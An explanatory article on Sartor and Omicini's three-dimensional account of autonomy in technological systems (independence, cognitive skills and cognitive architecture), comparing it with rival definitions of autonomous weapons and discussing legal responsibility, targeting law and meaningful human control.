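# Sartor and Omicini on the autonomy of technological systems and responsibility for autonomous weapons

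## The chapter and the disagreement about what autonomy means

Under the most common working definition, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The wording comes from a US Department of Defense directive, and many other official definitions resemble it. But *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots should work together, reports that there is no universally accepted definition or benchmark for deciding whether a system is a fully autonomous weapon. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared the official definitions of states and of bodies such as NATO. They found that the definitions stress different aspects of the weapons and so lead to different ways of handling the ethical and legal problems.

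In *The autonomy of technological systems and responsibilities for their use*, Sartor and Omicini (2016) asked what autonomy means in such systems and who answers for the harm when people deploy them. They proposed three dimensions of autonomy (independence, cognitive skills and cognitive architecture) and argued that a system can rank high on one and low on another. They then used these dimensions to examine responsibility and liability in the military domain.

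### The authors and the book

Giovanni Sartor is a legal theorist who also works in legal informatics, the study of law and computing. When the chapter appeared, he was a professor at the University of Bologna and at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence. Andrea Omicini is a professor of computer engineering at Bologna who studies multi-agent systems, in which many self-directed programs coordinate with one another.

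The chapter came out of a series of meetings at the European University Institute (EUI). Omicini spoke on autonomy at the first, a workshop in March 2013 where a small group of experts met to set a research agenda. The topic list in the workshop announcement, the EUI's *LaPfAMS 2013* (2013), already covers the subjects of both halves of the later chapter. The organisers wanted a taxonomy to distinguish kinds of military systems. They also warned that it is hard to hold such a system accountable for its behaviour, and that using one may also make it harder to hold the nearby humans responsible.

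A larger workshop followed on 24 and 25 April 2014 and led to *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a book edited by Bhuta, Beck and colleagues and published by Cambridge University Press. In it, roboticists, lawyers, philosophers and sociologists discuss a kind of weapon that, according to its front matter, did not yet exist. Sartor and Omicini's chapter runs from page 39 to page 74, in a part on the meanings of autonomy. It sits between a chapter by the roboticist Noel Sharkey on human supervision of weapons and one by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the media sociologist Jutta Weber on autonomy as something humans and machines have together. The editors otherwise kept the topic of responsibility for two later parts of the book, but this chapter discusses it alongside autonomy.

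The chapter has had a modest readership. The University of Bologna's repository listed 28 Scopus citations on 19 May 2026, almost ten years after publication. Santosuosso and Bottalico summarised the scheme early on, in *Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides for a talk on robotics and law in Munich. They dated the scheme 2015, so a version was probably circulating before the book came out.

### From the 2014 talk to the published scheme

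Sartor had arranged the subject differently in a 2014 talk, *The Autonomy of Automated Systems*. According to the abstract, he planned to begin by distinguishing automaticity, autonomy and teleology (the organisation of a system around goals it pursues). He would then discuss cognitive delegation, which means handing a machine the judgements needed to reach a goal as well as the physical actions, followed by "normative and moral autonomy" and finally liability.

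Military planners were familiar with the distinction between automatic and autonomous systems. Omicini presented a version from a Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems in *On Autonomy*, his lecture slides for the academic year 2013/14. According to the roadmap, an automatic system can follow a path that someone else has laid down and correct for small disturbances, but it cannot work out the path from a goal. An autonomous system chooses its own behaviour to reach a goal that humans have set.

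In the published 2016 abstract, Sartor and Omicini no longer treat autonomy, automaticity and teleology as three parallel concepts. Autonomy is now the overall heading, and teleology is one aspect of cognitive architecture. Independence seems to cover much of what automaticity covered before, and cognitive skills seem to take the place of the material on delegation. The abstract no longer mentions moral autonomy, in the sense of a capacity to give oneself the moral law. It adds multi-level autonomy, which concerns systems whose parts are themselves autonomous. This addition probably came from Omicini, since his slides devote a whole part to it and Sartor's own abstract doesn't mention it.

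Two abstracts are weak evidence for a change of mind, but the new arrangement has a practical effect. Using dimensions, one can describe a machine before deciding whether to call it automatic or autonomous, whereas treating automaticity and autonomy as separate concepts requires making that decision first.

### Three definitions

The chapter opens with definitions that other people had put forward, which Sartor and Omicini sort into three approaches.

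The first approach equates autonomy with "sustained independent action". Sartor and Omicini illustrate it with two definitions from American military research. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, defines autonomy as a capability, or set of capabilities, that allows some action of a system to be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney 2008), a report for the US Navy, defines autonomy in machines as the capacity to operate in the real world "without any form of external control" after activation, at least in some areas of operation and for extended periods. The chapter credits this second definition to the roboticist George Bekey. Sartor and Omicini take the two definitions to share the idea that the system can accomplish a task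 by itself, without needing another agent, human or artificial, to monitor or govern it once it has started.

That reading is a little stronger than the Defense Science Board's own position. The Board attached autonomy to a particular action, whereas Sartor and Omicini speak of the system as autonomous. The Board also insisted that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", and it objected to treating autonomy as an intrinsic property of a vehicle in isolation. It rejected a single scale too, and advised the Pentagon to abandon "levels of autonomy" because a mission involves many functions. Some may need a human decision while the computer handles others, so one machine can be at several levels at once. The Board wanted designers to ask instead which cognitive functions go to the human and which to the computer, and how that division shifts during a mission.

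Bekey's definition has a different kind of limitation. Lin and colleagues stipulated it as a working definition to avoid getting stuck in a debate about words, and they expressly set aside moral responsibility, free will and personhood. Because of that exclusion, the definition is unlikely, on its own, to be enough to determine who is to blame when a robot kills the wrong person, though it may work well enough for describing robots.

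Sartor and Omicini take the second approach from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Russell and Norvig understand autonomy as an agent's capacity to learn what it can to make up for "partial or incorrect prior knowledge". An autonomous system can extend or revise the knowledge it started with, so nobody has to reprogram it or send it new instructions when it meets a situation its designers did not foresee. A machine that works alone on fixed instructions has no autonomy in this sense, however well it performs.

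The third approach comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two Italian cognitive scientists who study how artificial agents reason and cooperate. For them, autonomy depends on what happens between a stimulus and the response. An autonomous system tends towards certain results because of its own internal constraints or representations. It interprets its environment and selects which stimuli to attend to, and its behaviour depends partly on its internal states. Sartor and Omicini explain that such a system takes in the stimulus, adjusts its internal states by its own standards and procedures, and acts on the result.

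How much inner life this requires is open to dispute. In an earlier paper, which Omicini quoted in his lectures, Castelfranchi described an agent with full social autonomy. It has its own goals, it adopts someone else's goal only as a means to one of them, and outsiders can change its goals only by changing its beliefs. No army would want a weapon like that, since it would obey orders only when doing so served its own goals. Omicini required much less. For him, a software agent is autonomous if it controls its own execution and contains the criterion by which it does so, whether or not it has a goal. Other programs can send it information but cannot invoke it.

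### One door, three verdicts

*Lesson_12_Intelligent_Weapons*, a set of student notes on a lecture that reports Sartor's views, begins with the question of whether a door opened by a proximity sensor is autonomous. The notes contain no answer, so the answers below are inferences from the wording of the three definitions.

On the first approach the answer is yes. The door's one task is to open when somebody comes near, and it does this for years with no one directing it. One might object that the person walking up to the door controls it from outside. But that person supplies only a trigger, and the door will open just as readily for someone who is merely passing. (Lin and colleagues could accept the door as autonomous and still deny that it is a robot, because they require a robot to think in a "deliberative, non-mechanical sense".)

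On Russell and Norvig's definition, the door is not autonomous. Suppose the installers aimed the sensor badly, so that it detects pedestrians on the pavement. The door then has, in effect, a false built-in assumption that anyone within two metres wants to come in. However long it has been running, it will open for every pedestrian until a technician moves the sensor.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's approach gives a less clear result. In the simplest door, a signal from the sensor starts the motor without anything worth calling a cognitive structure in between. Most real doors have a timer, or some record of whether they are already open, so their behaviour depends slightly on an internal state. Since Sartor and Omicini treat autonomy as a matter of degree in all three approaches, such a door is probably hardly autonomous at all under this one.

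A small change to the door shows how the second and third approaches differ. If the door has a counter that tracks how many people are in the room, and a rule to stay shut when the room is full, the same stimulus, a person approaching, produces different behaviour depending on the recorded count. This is a modest case of an internal state governing a response. But the door still learns nothing in Russell and Norvig's sense, because it won't correct the limit in its rule if that limit is wrong.

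The disagreement could be seen as people with different jobs using one word for different things. The Defense Science Board was advising on what to buy and how to design it, while Russell and Norvig were explaining how to build agents that cope with the unfamiliar. That explanation may be enough for engineers, but it is less useful to lawyers, because a treaty or military directive that restricts "autonomous" weapons has to apply to some machines and not to others. A rule built on the first approach would cover a weapon with a simple fixed program that nobody is watching. A rule built on the second would not cover that weapon, but would cover one that revises its picture of a target during a mission, perhaps even with an operator watching.

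### Loops, the law of war and the responsibility gap

Military writers often avoid the word "autonomy" and instead describe where the human stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of detecting a target, deciding and firing. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only when a person gives the command. A weapon with a human on the loop can proceed by itself while a person supervises and can step in to stop it. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects and attacks targets with nobody able to intervene. Kopeć, in *Out of the Loop*, put armed drones such as the Predator and Reaper in the first group and defensive systems such as the American Aegis and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome in the second. These defensive systems have to deal with incoming missiles or aircraft at very short notice.

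The same weapon can move between these groups. In slides for ISODARCO, an international school on disarmament, the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini described the SGR-A1, a stationary South Korean sentry robot. It identifies and tracks possible targets so a person can decide whether to fire, but its users can also set it to decide and fire without a prior human command. So a weapon's group depends on how people are using it at the time, and is little indication of how sophisticated it is.

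Every attack has to comply with international humanitarian law, the body of law on conduct in war. Two of its principles, distinction and proportionality, come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires the parties to direct their attacks at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an otherwise lawful attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. For a machine, distinction is largely a matter of recognising what is there, although this can be very hard when fighters wear no uniform. Proportionality requires judging how much a military goal is worth in civilian lives, and critics in *Lesson_12_Intelligent_Weapons* doubt that an autonomous weapon could do this.

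When an attack breaks these rules, people usually look for the person responsible, but with an autonomous weapon they may not find one. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes a wrong and no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. The best-known example is in *Killer Robots* by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, where an autonomous weapon is involved in what would normally count as a war crime. Sparrow concluded that the programmers, the officer who ordered the weapon's use and the machine itself are all unsatisfactory candidates for responsibility.

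## Three dimensions of autonomy

Sparrow's argument concerns a weapon whose decisions nobody controls closely enough to be held responsible for them. To judge whether a real weapon fits that description, we need to know how much it does without direction, which judgements it makes, and what happens inside it between sensing and acting. Writers on military AI often combine these into a single quantity. According to *Meaningful Human Command*, most of the literature accepts that autonomy is a spectrum of capabilities. Sartor and Omicini treat them as separate, orthogonal dimensions, meaning that "a system can exhibit very different levels of autonomy under each dimension".

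The best argument for separating the dimensions is that a single scale cannot sensibly rank a land mine against a drone. A mine can lie in the ground for years with nobody directing it, but it can only register pressure. A drone might find a vehicle, predict where it is heading and plan an approach, but then wait for a person to approve the shot. The mine operates with less outside direction and the drone exercises more judgement, so which is more autonomous depends on which of these autonomy means.

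A rule that requires human approval stops the drone from firing alone, but the machine still selects which vehicles to show the operator. In his lecture slides, *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, Omicini (2018) asked who pulls the trigger, who decides to pull it, and "based on what evidence". An operator who presses the button may have done no more than pull the trigger.

### Independence

For Sartor and Omicini, independence means that a system can accomplish a task by itself. A system is more independent if it can do more of the task, or work for longer, before somebody has to step in. The student notes on Sartor's lecture, *Lesson_12_Intelligent_Weapons*, illustrate these degrees with aircraft. Pilots once had to do everything. Later, collision-avoidance systems could steer aircraft apart without human intervention. Some drones now handle the whole flight from take-off, possibly including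 firing a missile that finds its own target.

A drone, like Omicini's software agents, can receive information without giving up control. A radio link reduces the drone's independence if it carries steering commands, but not if it carries weather reports.

The score also depends on the task. According to the lecture notes, a drone that waits for approval still counts as independent, because the human only verifies the target and authorises the shot. That is reasonable if the task is finding targets, but less convincing if it is destroying them, since the drone cannot do that alone. The scheme works better if one names the task first, much as the Defense Science Board wanted designers to consider one function at a time.

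### Cognitive skills

According to the lecture notes, a land mine is independent but not autonomous, because it merely reacts to a change in its surroundings. A system becomes autonomous when it takes on some high-level cognitive task. The example in the notes is a drone that measures the wind and its own position, uses the data to forecast the weather, plans a route and follows it.

A system scores higher on this dimension if it can do more of these tasks and do them under harder conditions. Recognising a tank in an open desert is easier than recognising one under camouflage netting in a village. If Russell and Norvig are right about the importance of learning, a machine that can learn what its designers left out should also score higher than one that can handle only what they foresaw.

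Cognitive delegation grows with these skills. A commander who lays a mine has already judged that anyone who steps there is an acceptable target, and hands over a physical act. With a skilled drone, the commander sets a goal and leaves the particular judgements to the machine, including some the commander may never see.

If independence is a dimension of autonomy, as in the 2016 abstract, the mine has a good deal of autonomy on that dimension. But in the lecture, at least as a student recorded it, the mine has none. Sartor may have used "autonomous" there only for systems that also reach some threshold of cognitive skill. The scheme doesn't need such a threshold and is probably more useful without one.

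### Cognitive architecture and adaptiveness

Cognitive architecture concerns how a system works internally, which can differ greatly between two machines that perform the same task equally well. One might look up each sensor reading in a fixed table of responses, while the other keeps a model of its surroundings, updates it and acts on it. A system scores higher on this dimension the more its behaviour depends on its own internal states and the less directly it depends on the current stimulus.

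Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, called this autonomy from stimuli and distinguished it from autonomy from other agents. Omicini illustrated the general idea by comparing animals with plants. Stimulus and response are less tightly connected in animals, because an animal can strengthen a signal internally, compare it with other signals and remember it. The environment therefore affects the animal's behaviour but does not determine it alone.

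Adaptiveness is the first of three aspects of architecture that Sartor and Omicini distinguish. An adaptive system changes its internal states in response to its environment to perform better. A drone adapts slightly when it detects a crosswind and corrects its estimate of its own drift. It adapts much more if it revises its rules for recognising vehicles after a week over unfamiliar terrain, and it then differs from the machine that testers approved before the mission. According to the Pentagon roadmap in Omicini's slides, a system with machine learning can develop modified strategies for selecting its own behaviour.

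Adaptiveness overlaps with the learning that Russell and Norvig had in mind, but the two differ, because a machine can owe its skills to learning that stopped before anyone used it. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, describe supervised learning, in which people label examples and a program learns to sort new cases in the same way. If engineers train a target recogniser like this and stop its learning before it is used, it may be very skilled in the field without being adaptive there.

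Even a machine that does not learn, and so scores low on adaptiveness, can behave unpredictably. Pianca and Santucci give the example of simulated robots that have simple stimulus-action responses but behave in complex and unpredictable ways because their bodies interact with the physics of their surroundings.

### Given goals and self-made goals

The second aspect of architecture is teleology. A machine can have a goal in two ways, a distinction Omicini took from Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi. A goal-governed system explicitly represents its goal and uses that representation to select actions. A goal-oriented system has no internal representation of the goal, but its designer has built it so that its behaviour leads there. A planner that stores "reach the bridge by noon" and compares routes is goal-governed, while a simple heat-seeking missile that keeps turning towards the hottest point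 in view could be only goal-oriented.

Castelfranchi separately distinguished executive from motivational autonomy, according to where an agent's goals come from. An agent with executive autonomy receives a goal and achieves it by its own means, while one with motivational autonomy generates its own goals. In Omicini's summary, executive autonomy "is not enough for real autonomy", which also requires an agent to have goals of its own.

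By that standard, a weapon that does exactly what its commander wants would never be really autonomous, however capable it was. This seems too strict for the law of war, which has to deal with machines that kill the wrong people while pursuing their commander's goal. Sartor and Omicini's scheme avoids the problem because a machine can be classified under it as having a high degree of executive autonomy and no motivational autonomy.

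The line between the two is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Pianca and Santucci described three stages, in which a robot learns how to perform an assigned task, chooses which tasks to work on from a set that people have defined, or discovers possible goals and chooses among them. They wrote in 2022 that a robot's final goals had so far always come from people, though those goals could be very general. In research on open-ended learning, programmers give a robot a goal such as "be curious" and let it set its own tasks.

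A military order could have the same structure. Suppose a commander tells a drone to protect a convoy, and the drone works out that it should destroy a truck parked on a ridge. The commander set the final goal, but the drone set the intermediate goal, and carrying it out kills somebody. Under Castelfranchi's distinction, this is still executive autonomy because the drone adopted its goal only as a means to the commander's. But the more general the order, the more of the morally important choices are left to the machine. So it matters how specific the human's goal was, as well as whether a human set it.

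### Describing a machine by its beliefs and goals

It is open to question whether we can legitimately say that a drone "works out" what to do. In *Cognitive automata and the law*, Sartor (2009) defended such language for software agents that make contracts, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's framework of three ways to explain what an object does.

In the physical stance, we predict behaviour from the laws of nature. For example, we can calculate that a dropped stone will be falling at about 5 metres per second after half a second. In the design stance, we assume that an artefact will do what its designer built it to do. Sartor observed that nobody could predict a laptop's behaviour from the physics of its circuits, so we rely on its design and examine its components when something goes wrong. In the intentional stance, we treat the object as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and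 desires. Sartor argued that this is the best way to understand the behaviour of software agents, and that their cognitive states matter legally when users let them make choices without review.

The same approach could help after an accident with a weapon. Suppose an interceptor shoots down an airliner. If it mistook the airliner for a missile while trying to protect the city, investigators would examine how it recognises targets. If it recognised the airliner correctly and fired anyway, they would examine its goals or its rules for choosing.

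One objection is that this treats machines as equal to people. Sartor replied that a machine's cognitive states can help determine the legal position of humans and companies without giving the machine interests that the law must protect. He also said that lawyers did not first have to settle what a mind is, since he was offering only "rather superficial considerations" compatible with common sense. A more practical worry, which Omicini illustrated with animism, is that people will take the intentional stance towards almost anything. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's view that ascribing beliefs to a machine is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it.

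McCarthy's test is sensible, but it cannot settle how teleological a weapon is. We can predict a heat-seeking missile's flight quite well by assuming that it wants to reach the engine, even if nothing in the missile represents an engine or a wish to reach one. Because Sartor and Omicini place teleology under architecture, what the machine contains seems a better measure than how convenient it is to describe it as having goals.

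### A swarm and its members

Omicini introduced the third aspect, multi-level autonomy, in his part of *The Autonomy of Automated Systems* to extend the discussion to multi-agent and self-organising systems. In a self-organising system, order arises from interactions among the parts, without a central plan.

A swarm of small drones can search a valley thoroughly without any drone having a plan of the search. Each drone keeps its distance from its neighbours, marks on a shared map the ground it has covered, and heads for the nearest unmarked patch. If one crashes, the others fill the gap without needing to register the crash. Engineers have used this sort of indirect coordination in practice. Omicini mentions automated guided vehicles that follow "digital pheromones", signals modelled on the chemical trails of ants.

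Suppose a second swarm has ten much better drones, each able to plan a route and recognise vehicles, but a ground station sends every drone a route and a target. These drones are more skilled than those in the first swarm, yet the group does nothing without outside direction. An inspector who looked only at the individual drones would probably conclude, wrongly, that the second swarm is more autonomous.

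Omicini explains why in his slides. The autonomy of a self-organising system depends on the models and mechanisms that its builders use to connect the components, and it does not follow "straightforwardly" from the components' own autonomy. He concluded that one cannot state a clear relationship between the two in advance. He was right not to claim that there is no relationship, because a swarm of drones that cannot see will not find anything. An assessor therefore has to examine both the members and the way they interact.

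The answer also depends on what the swarm is supposed to be autonomous from. It is partly autonomous from its designer, who does not fix how it will develop over time. But a well-engineered swarm still tends towards the goals the designer gave it. The environment influences the swarm without directly driving it. Omicini expected artificial systems of this kind to have executive autonomy without motivational autonomy, and he warned that they would make responsibility and liability harder to assign.

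The lecture notes credit Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, with the insight that autonomy can arise from components that are not autonomous. Omicini's earlier slides, by contrast, state that the components of autonomous systems should be autonomous. The disagreement may be mostly about wording, since Omicini counts a program as autonomous if it controls its own execution, and even the simple drones in the valley could meet that standard.

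### Five weapons

The table places five weapons on the three dimensions. Only a few of the placements are Sartor's own, and those come from the student notes on his lecture. The others apply the scheme to typical versions of each weapon, so a particular model could score differently.

| Weapon | Independence | Cognitive skills | Cognitive architecture | Whose placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | High once laid | Almost none | Minimal: pressure sets off the charge | Independence and skills: Sartor's lecture. Architecture: application |
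| Homing missile | High after launch | Narrow: tracks a target and steers | Low: corrects its course towards a built-in goal | Independence: Sartor's lecture. Rest: application |
| Drone that waits for approval | High for flight and search, low for the attack as a whole | High: senses, predicts and plans | Moderate to high: plans towards a given goal and may adapt | High independence and skills: Sartor's lecture. Low independence for the attack, and architecture: application |
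| Missile interceptor | High during an engagement, though people may supervise | High but narrow: detects a missile and predicts its path | Moderate: updates its tracks under fixed goals and rules | Application; the lecture notes only give Iron Dome as an example of a lawful autonomous weapon |
| Self-organising swarm | High for the group | Low for each member, higher for the group | High at group level: reorganises itself towards a given goal | Application of Omicini's slides |

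### How separate are the dimensions?

Taken literally, Sartor and Omicini's claim requires only that one system can rank high on one dimension and low on another. The land mine and the waiting drone show this for independence and skills. The frozen target recogniser shows it for skills and architecture, since it is skilled but not adaptive. So does a household thermostat that learns when the family gets up, which adapts but has hardly any skill.

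One could reply that the mine scores high on independence only because its task is to wait and explode, and the ground around it hardly changes. If its task were to stop enemy soldiers while sparing children on their way to school, it could not do this alone for even a minute. Skill therefore seems to be a precondition of independence when the task is demanding and the setting changes.

Several sources connect these dimensions. In Sartor and Omicini's reading of Russell and Norvig, a system that can extend its knowledge doesn't need new directives in novel situations, which makes independence a result of cognitive skill. In the roadmap that Omicini used, the Pentagon distinguishes autonomous systems by their ability to keep pursuing a goal when unforeseeable events occur. That description combines all three dimensions. *Challenges for artificial cognitive systems* (2025) calls autonomy a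 necessary feature of systems that can deal with the real world. It sets out a progression from machines with imposed goals in a known environment, through machines that cope with unknown environments, to machines that develop new goals.

Pianca and Santucci order machine learning methods by how much independence each gives the machine, but this ordering is weaker evidence against Sartor and Omicini than it first appears. Supervised learning comes lowest, since people supply the task and the labelled answers. Reinforcement learning, where a program finds its own solution by trial and error, comes higher, although a programmer still defines the reward. The ordering concerns independence from the programmer while the machine learns, whereas Sartor and Omicini mean independence from an operator while the machine works. For example, a recogniser that needed thousands of human labels in the laboratory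 can run for months without human help.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on how one interprets the word "accomplish". If a system is independent only when it accomplishes its task, independence in a changing setting requires skill, and the dimensions are not fully separate. If the system only has to keep operating without direction, it needs no skill. In this second sense, a crude weapon that an army sends into a crowded city and leaves running for a week would be independent even if it worked badly.

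The boundary between skills and architecture is harder to defend. Planning is a cognitive skill, but it is difficult to see how a machine could plan without representing a goal, which belongs to teleology. Swarms are a partial exception. Omicini describes programs in which simple artificial ants together find good solutions to routing problems that no single ant could solve, but the group still needs an organisation that steers it towards solutions. Learning also appears on both sides, as a cognitive skill in Russell and Norvig's definition and as adaptiveness under architecture.

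Sartor later used the three dimensions together in *Contracts in the Infosphere* (2018), a chapter on contracts made by machines. He characterised autonomy as including independence of action, high-level cognitive skills and an adaptive or teleologic architecture. He argued that agents with this autonomy are the real authors of the contracts they conclude, though the legal effects fall on their users. Independence alone would not support this claim, because the argument requires a machine with beliefs, goals and discretion.

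The claim that still holds is that a system's level on one dimension doesn't establish its level on another, and it is strongest for independence and skills. A weapon needs considerable skill to work well for a long time in a changing place, so the two will often rise together in well-designed weapons. But an inspector who learns that a weapon can operate alone for a month still doesn't know whether it can tell a soldier from a farmer, and has to test for that separately.

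## Rival definitions and where legal rules draw the line

Such tests would give an inspector a profile of a weapon, but a government could not tell from it whether the weapon needs special approval or comes under a treaty. Engineers, states and lawyers have mostly used other definitions to decide that.

### Single scales

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it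 informs the human afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems used four levels of autonomy. A person makes all the decisions for a "human operated" system. A "human delegated" system performs functions such as engine control when a person switches them on. A "human supervised" system can start actions itself, but only within the tasks a person has given it. A "fully autonomous" system receives goals from people and turns them into tasks without human interaction, though a person can still step in, perhaps after a long delay.

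Scales like these are easy to put into a rule. A state could forbid any weapon above Sheridan's level 5, and a drone that waits for approval would only just be allowed. But a land mine detonates without an operator's involvement, so it would be at level 10, along with a machine that chose its own targets across a whole country. There may be good reasons to ban both, but the scale doesn't show that those reasons are different.

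Sheridan later moved away from rating a system's automation with a single number. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied levels of automation separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In 2012, the Defense Science Board also advised a function-by-function approach.

### Critical functions

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traced how the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with the law of war, decided which functions matter legally. Modern weapons automate many functions, such as navigation, flight control and self-diagnosis, and most of these raise no legal concern. In 2014 the ICRC therefore singled out four "critical functions": acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A year later it reduced them to selecting and attacking, with "select" now covering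 searching for, identifying and tracking a target.

This test leaves out much of what the three dimensions cover, such as whether a machine learns. That is mostly an advantage for a lawyer, but the test depends heavily on the meaning of "select". The Phalanx, a naval gun system in service since 1980, searches for incoming threats, evaluates them, tracks them and fires without operator input during the engagement. It selects its targets under the ICRC's 2015 wording. But the United Kingdom said at the UN in 2018 that the Phalanx only detects targets using parameters set by a controller, and cannot both detect and select them through its own reasoning.

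The US Department of Defense applies a similar test in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Most debates begin with the working definition of an autonomous weapon system in the January 2023 version, which Sari still cited in August 2026. Under this definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself is autonomous even when an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. So a missile can steer itself as it chases an aircraft and still be semi-autonomous, provided that a person picked the aircraft.

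Under the Pentagon's directive, autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, whereas semi-autonomous weapons don't. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for both.

The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons seem to overlap, because the first depends on what the weapon can do and the second on what its makers or users intend. A missile that could choose its own target, but which its users intend only for targets they have chosen, seems to satisfy both.

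### Internal states and delegated decisions

Taddeo and Blanchard wanted a value-neutral definition that people could accept before arguing about which weapons to allow. They compared official definitions and identified four essential aspects: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and purpose of use. They define an autonomous weapon system as an artificial agent that can change its internal states to achieve a given goal in a changing environment, without another agent directly intervening. It may also be able to change the rules that govern its own behaviour, but the definition doesn't require this. Its users deploy it to exert physical force, and it can identify, select or attack a target without intervention.

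Taddeo and Blanchard's definition comes closest to Sartor and Omicini's scheme, since it combines independence with a feature of the machine's architecture. But Taddeo and Blanchard set a threshold, while Sartor and Omicini only describe degrees. The threshold is quite low because the definition joins identifying, selecting and attacking with "or". A drone that finds vehicles by itself and then waits for permission to fire would count as autonomous, although the directive would class it as semi-autonomous. A ban on everything under the definition would therefore be broad. Taddeo and Blanchard avoid this by treating the degree of human control as a separate question, to be settled after classification.

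In *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2015), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, the legal scholar Tim McFarland argued that legal analysis should focus instead on which decisions people delegate to a machine and how this changes human decision-making. On this view, an autonomous weapon mostly moves human decisions to an earlier stage rather than removing them from an attack. People make these decisions in more general terms when they write the software or set the limits of a mission.

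I think this is the most useful of the four approaches for a lawyer, because the law of war gives duties to people.

Still, a lawyer who follows it must take some account of the machine's abilities. A commander can hand a judgement to a machine that is unable to make it, and whether doing so was lawful depends partly on what the machine could do.

### A missile given only a type of target

Suppose an aircrew programs a missile to attack any mobile rocket launcher of a certain model within an area of 100 square kilometres. The missile flies there, scans the ground, compares each vehicle with a stored profile and dives at the first match. Nobody on the crew has seen that launcher or knows where it is.

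Under the directive, the missile is probably autonomous, since the crew selected a type of target and the missile selected the individual one. Counting "every launcher in the area" as a "specific target group" to avoid this conclusion would stretch the phrase. It fits four launchers that a reconnaissance aircraft photographed in a quarry this morning, but an unknown number of launchers that may not be there is only a category.

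The same missile, unmodified, could fall on either side of the line depending on how the operator uses it. In a 2025 paper for the UN talks, the United States described missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Operators generally fire one when they expect it to find a particular target they have in mind. As Sari points out, if the operator widens the search so that the missile may attack any target in a class, its use gradually becomes autonomous target selection.

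That is also why the three dimensions cannot settle the case. They show that the missile is highly independent after launch, has one narrow skill and pursues a given goal with a fixed profile. This would tell an investigator where errors are likely, such as with a lorry that has the wrong silhouette, and that the missile has not changed since testers approved it. But its skills and architecture are the same when the crew fires it at the launchers in the quarry. The two cases differ in who chose the target, which is a matter of cognitive delegation.

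The choice matters because of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which also reflects customary law. Under this article, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to verify that its target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty concerns the particular object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the object the sensor detects is a launcher. The crew therefore cannot complete verification at launch, and the duty continues until a person or machine has identified the individual target. The ICRC, by contrast, suggests that the operator must complete verification before launch, which would make this use of the missile very hard to justify. The choice also affects the proportionality assessment, which presupposes a verified military target.

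Armies already have weapons much like this missile. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, which flies over an area looking for a target. According to Sari, it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human confirmation. People choose the area and the library, and the Harpy finds the individual radar.

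The evidence about the Turkish-made Kargu-2 is weaker. A UN panel reported its use against retreating forces in Libya in 2020 and described a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari observes that even if the panel was right, its account doesn't establish that the drone developed and validated a target entirely on board.

### Define autonomy, or require control?

All of these definitions leave hard cases, which makes a rule that needs no definition attractive. One such rule is meaningful human control, which requires that people understand and influence an attack enough to answer for it. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini defended it in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020) as a requirement for all weapons, autonomous or not. If the rule covers every weapon, including rifles, which easily meet the requirement because a person aims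 them, nobody has to decide first which weapons are autonomous.

A rule about human control has an advantage over a definition of autonomous weapons. If a treaty covered only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, an army could escape it by having a soldier approve each target the machine proposes, one every few seconds. States raised this worry about rubber-stamping in the UN talks. A rule about control would still apply to that army, and a court could ask whether the soldier's approval gave him any real control over the attacks.

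To answer, though, the court would have to find out what the soldier saw on the screen, how often the system mistook civilian vehicles for military ones, and whether it had changed since its last test. Amoroso and Tamburrini's own proposal also requires facts about the machine. They set out levels of human control, from a person who deliberates about the target to a program that attacks with no human involvement, and they favour strict control by default, with exceptions that states would agree on. A defensive system that shoots only at incoming munitions is a natural candidate for an exception, but states would have to describe what the system attacks and how.

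The ICRC takes both steps. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the definition in that July's UN draft the foundation for all the later provisions, including the one on human judgement and control. The ICRC also supported requiring a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, which it considered essential to meaningful human control.

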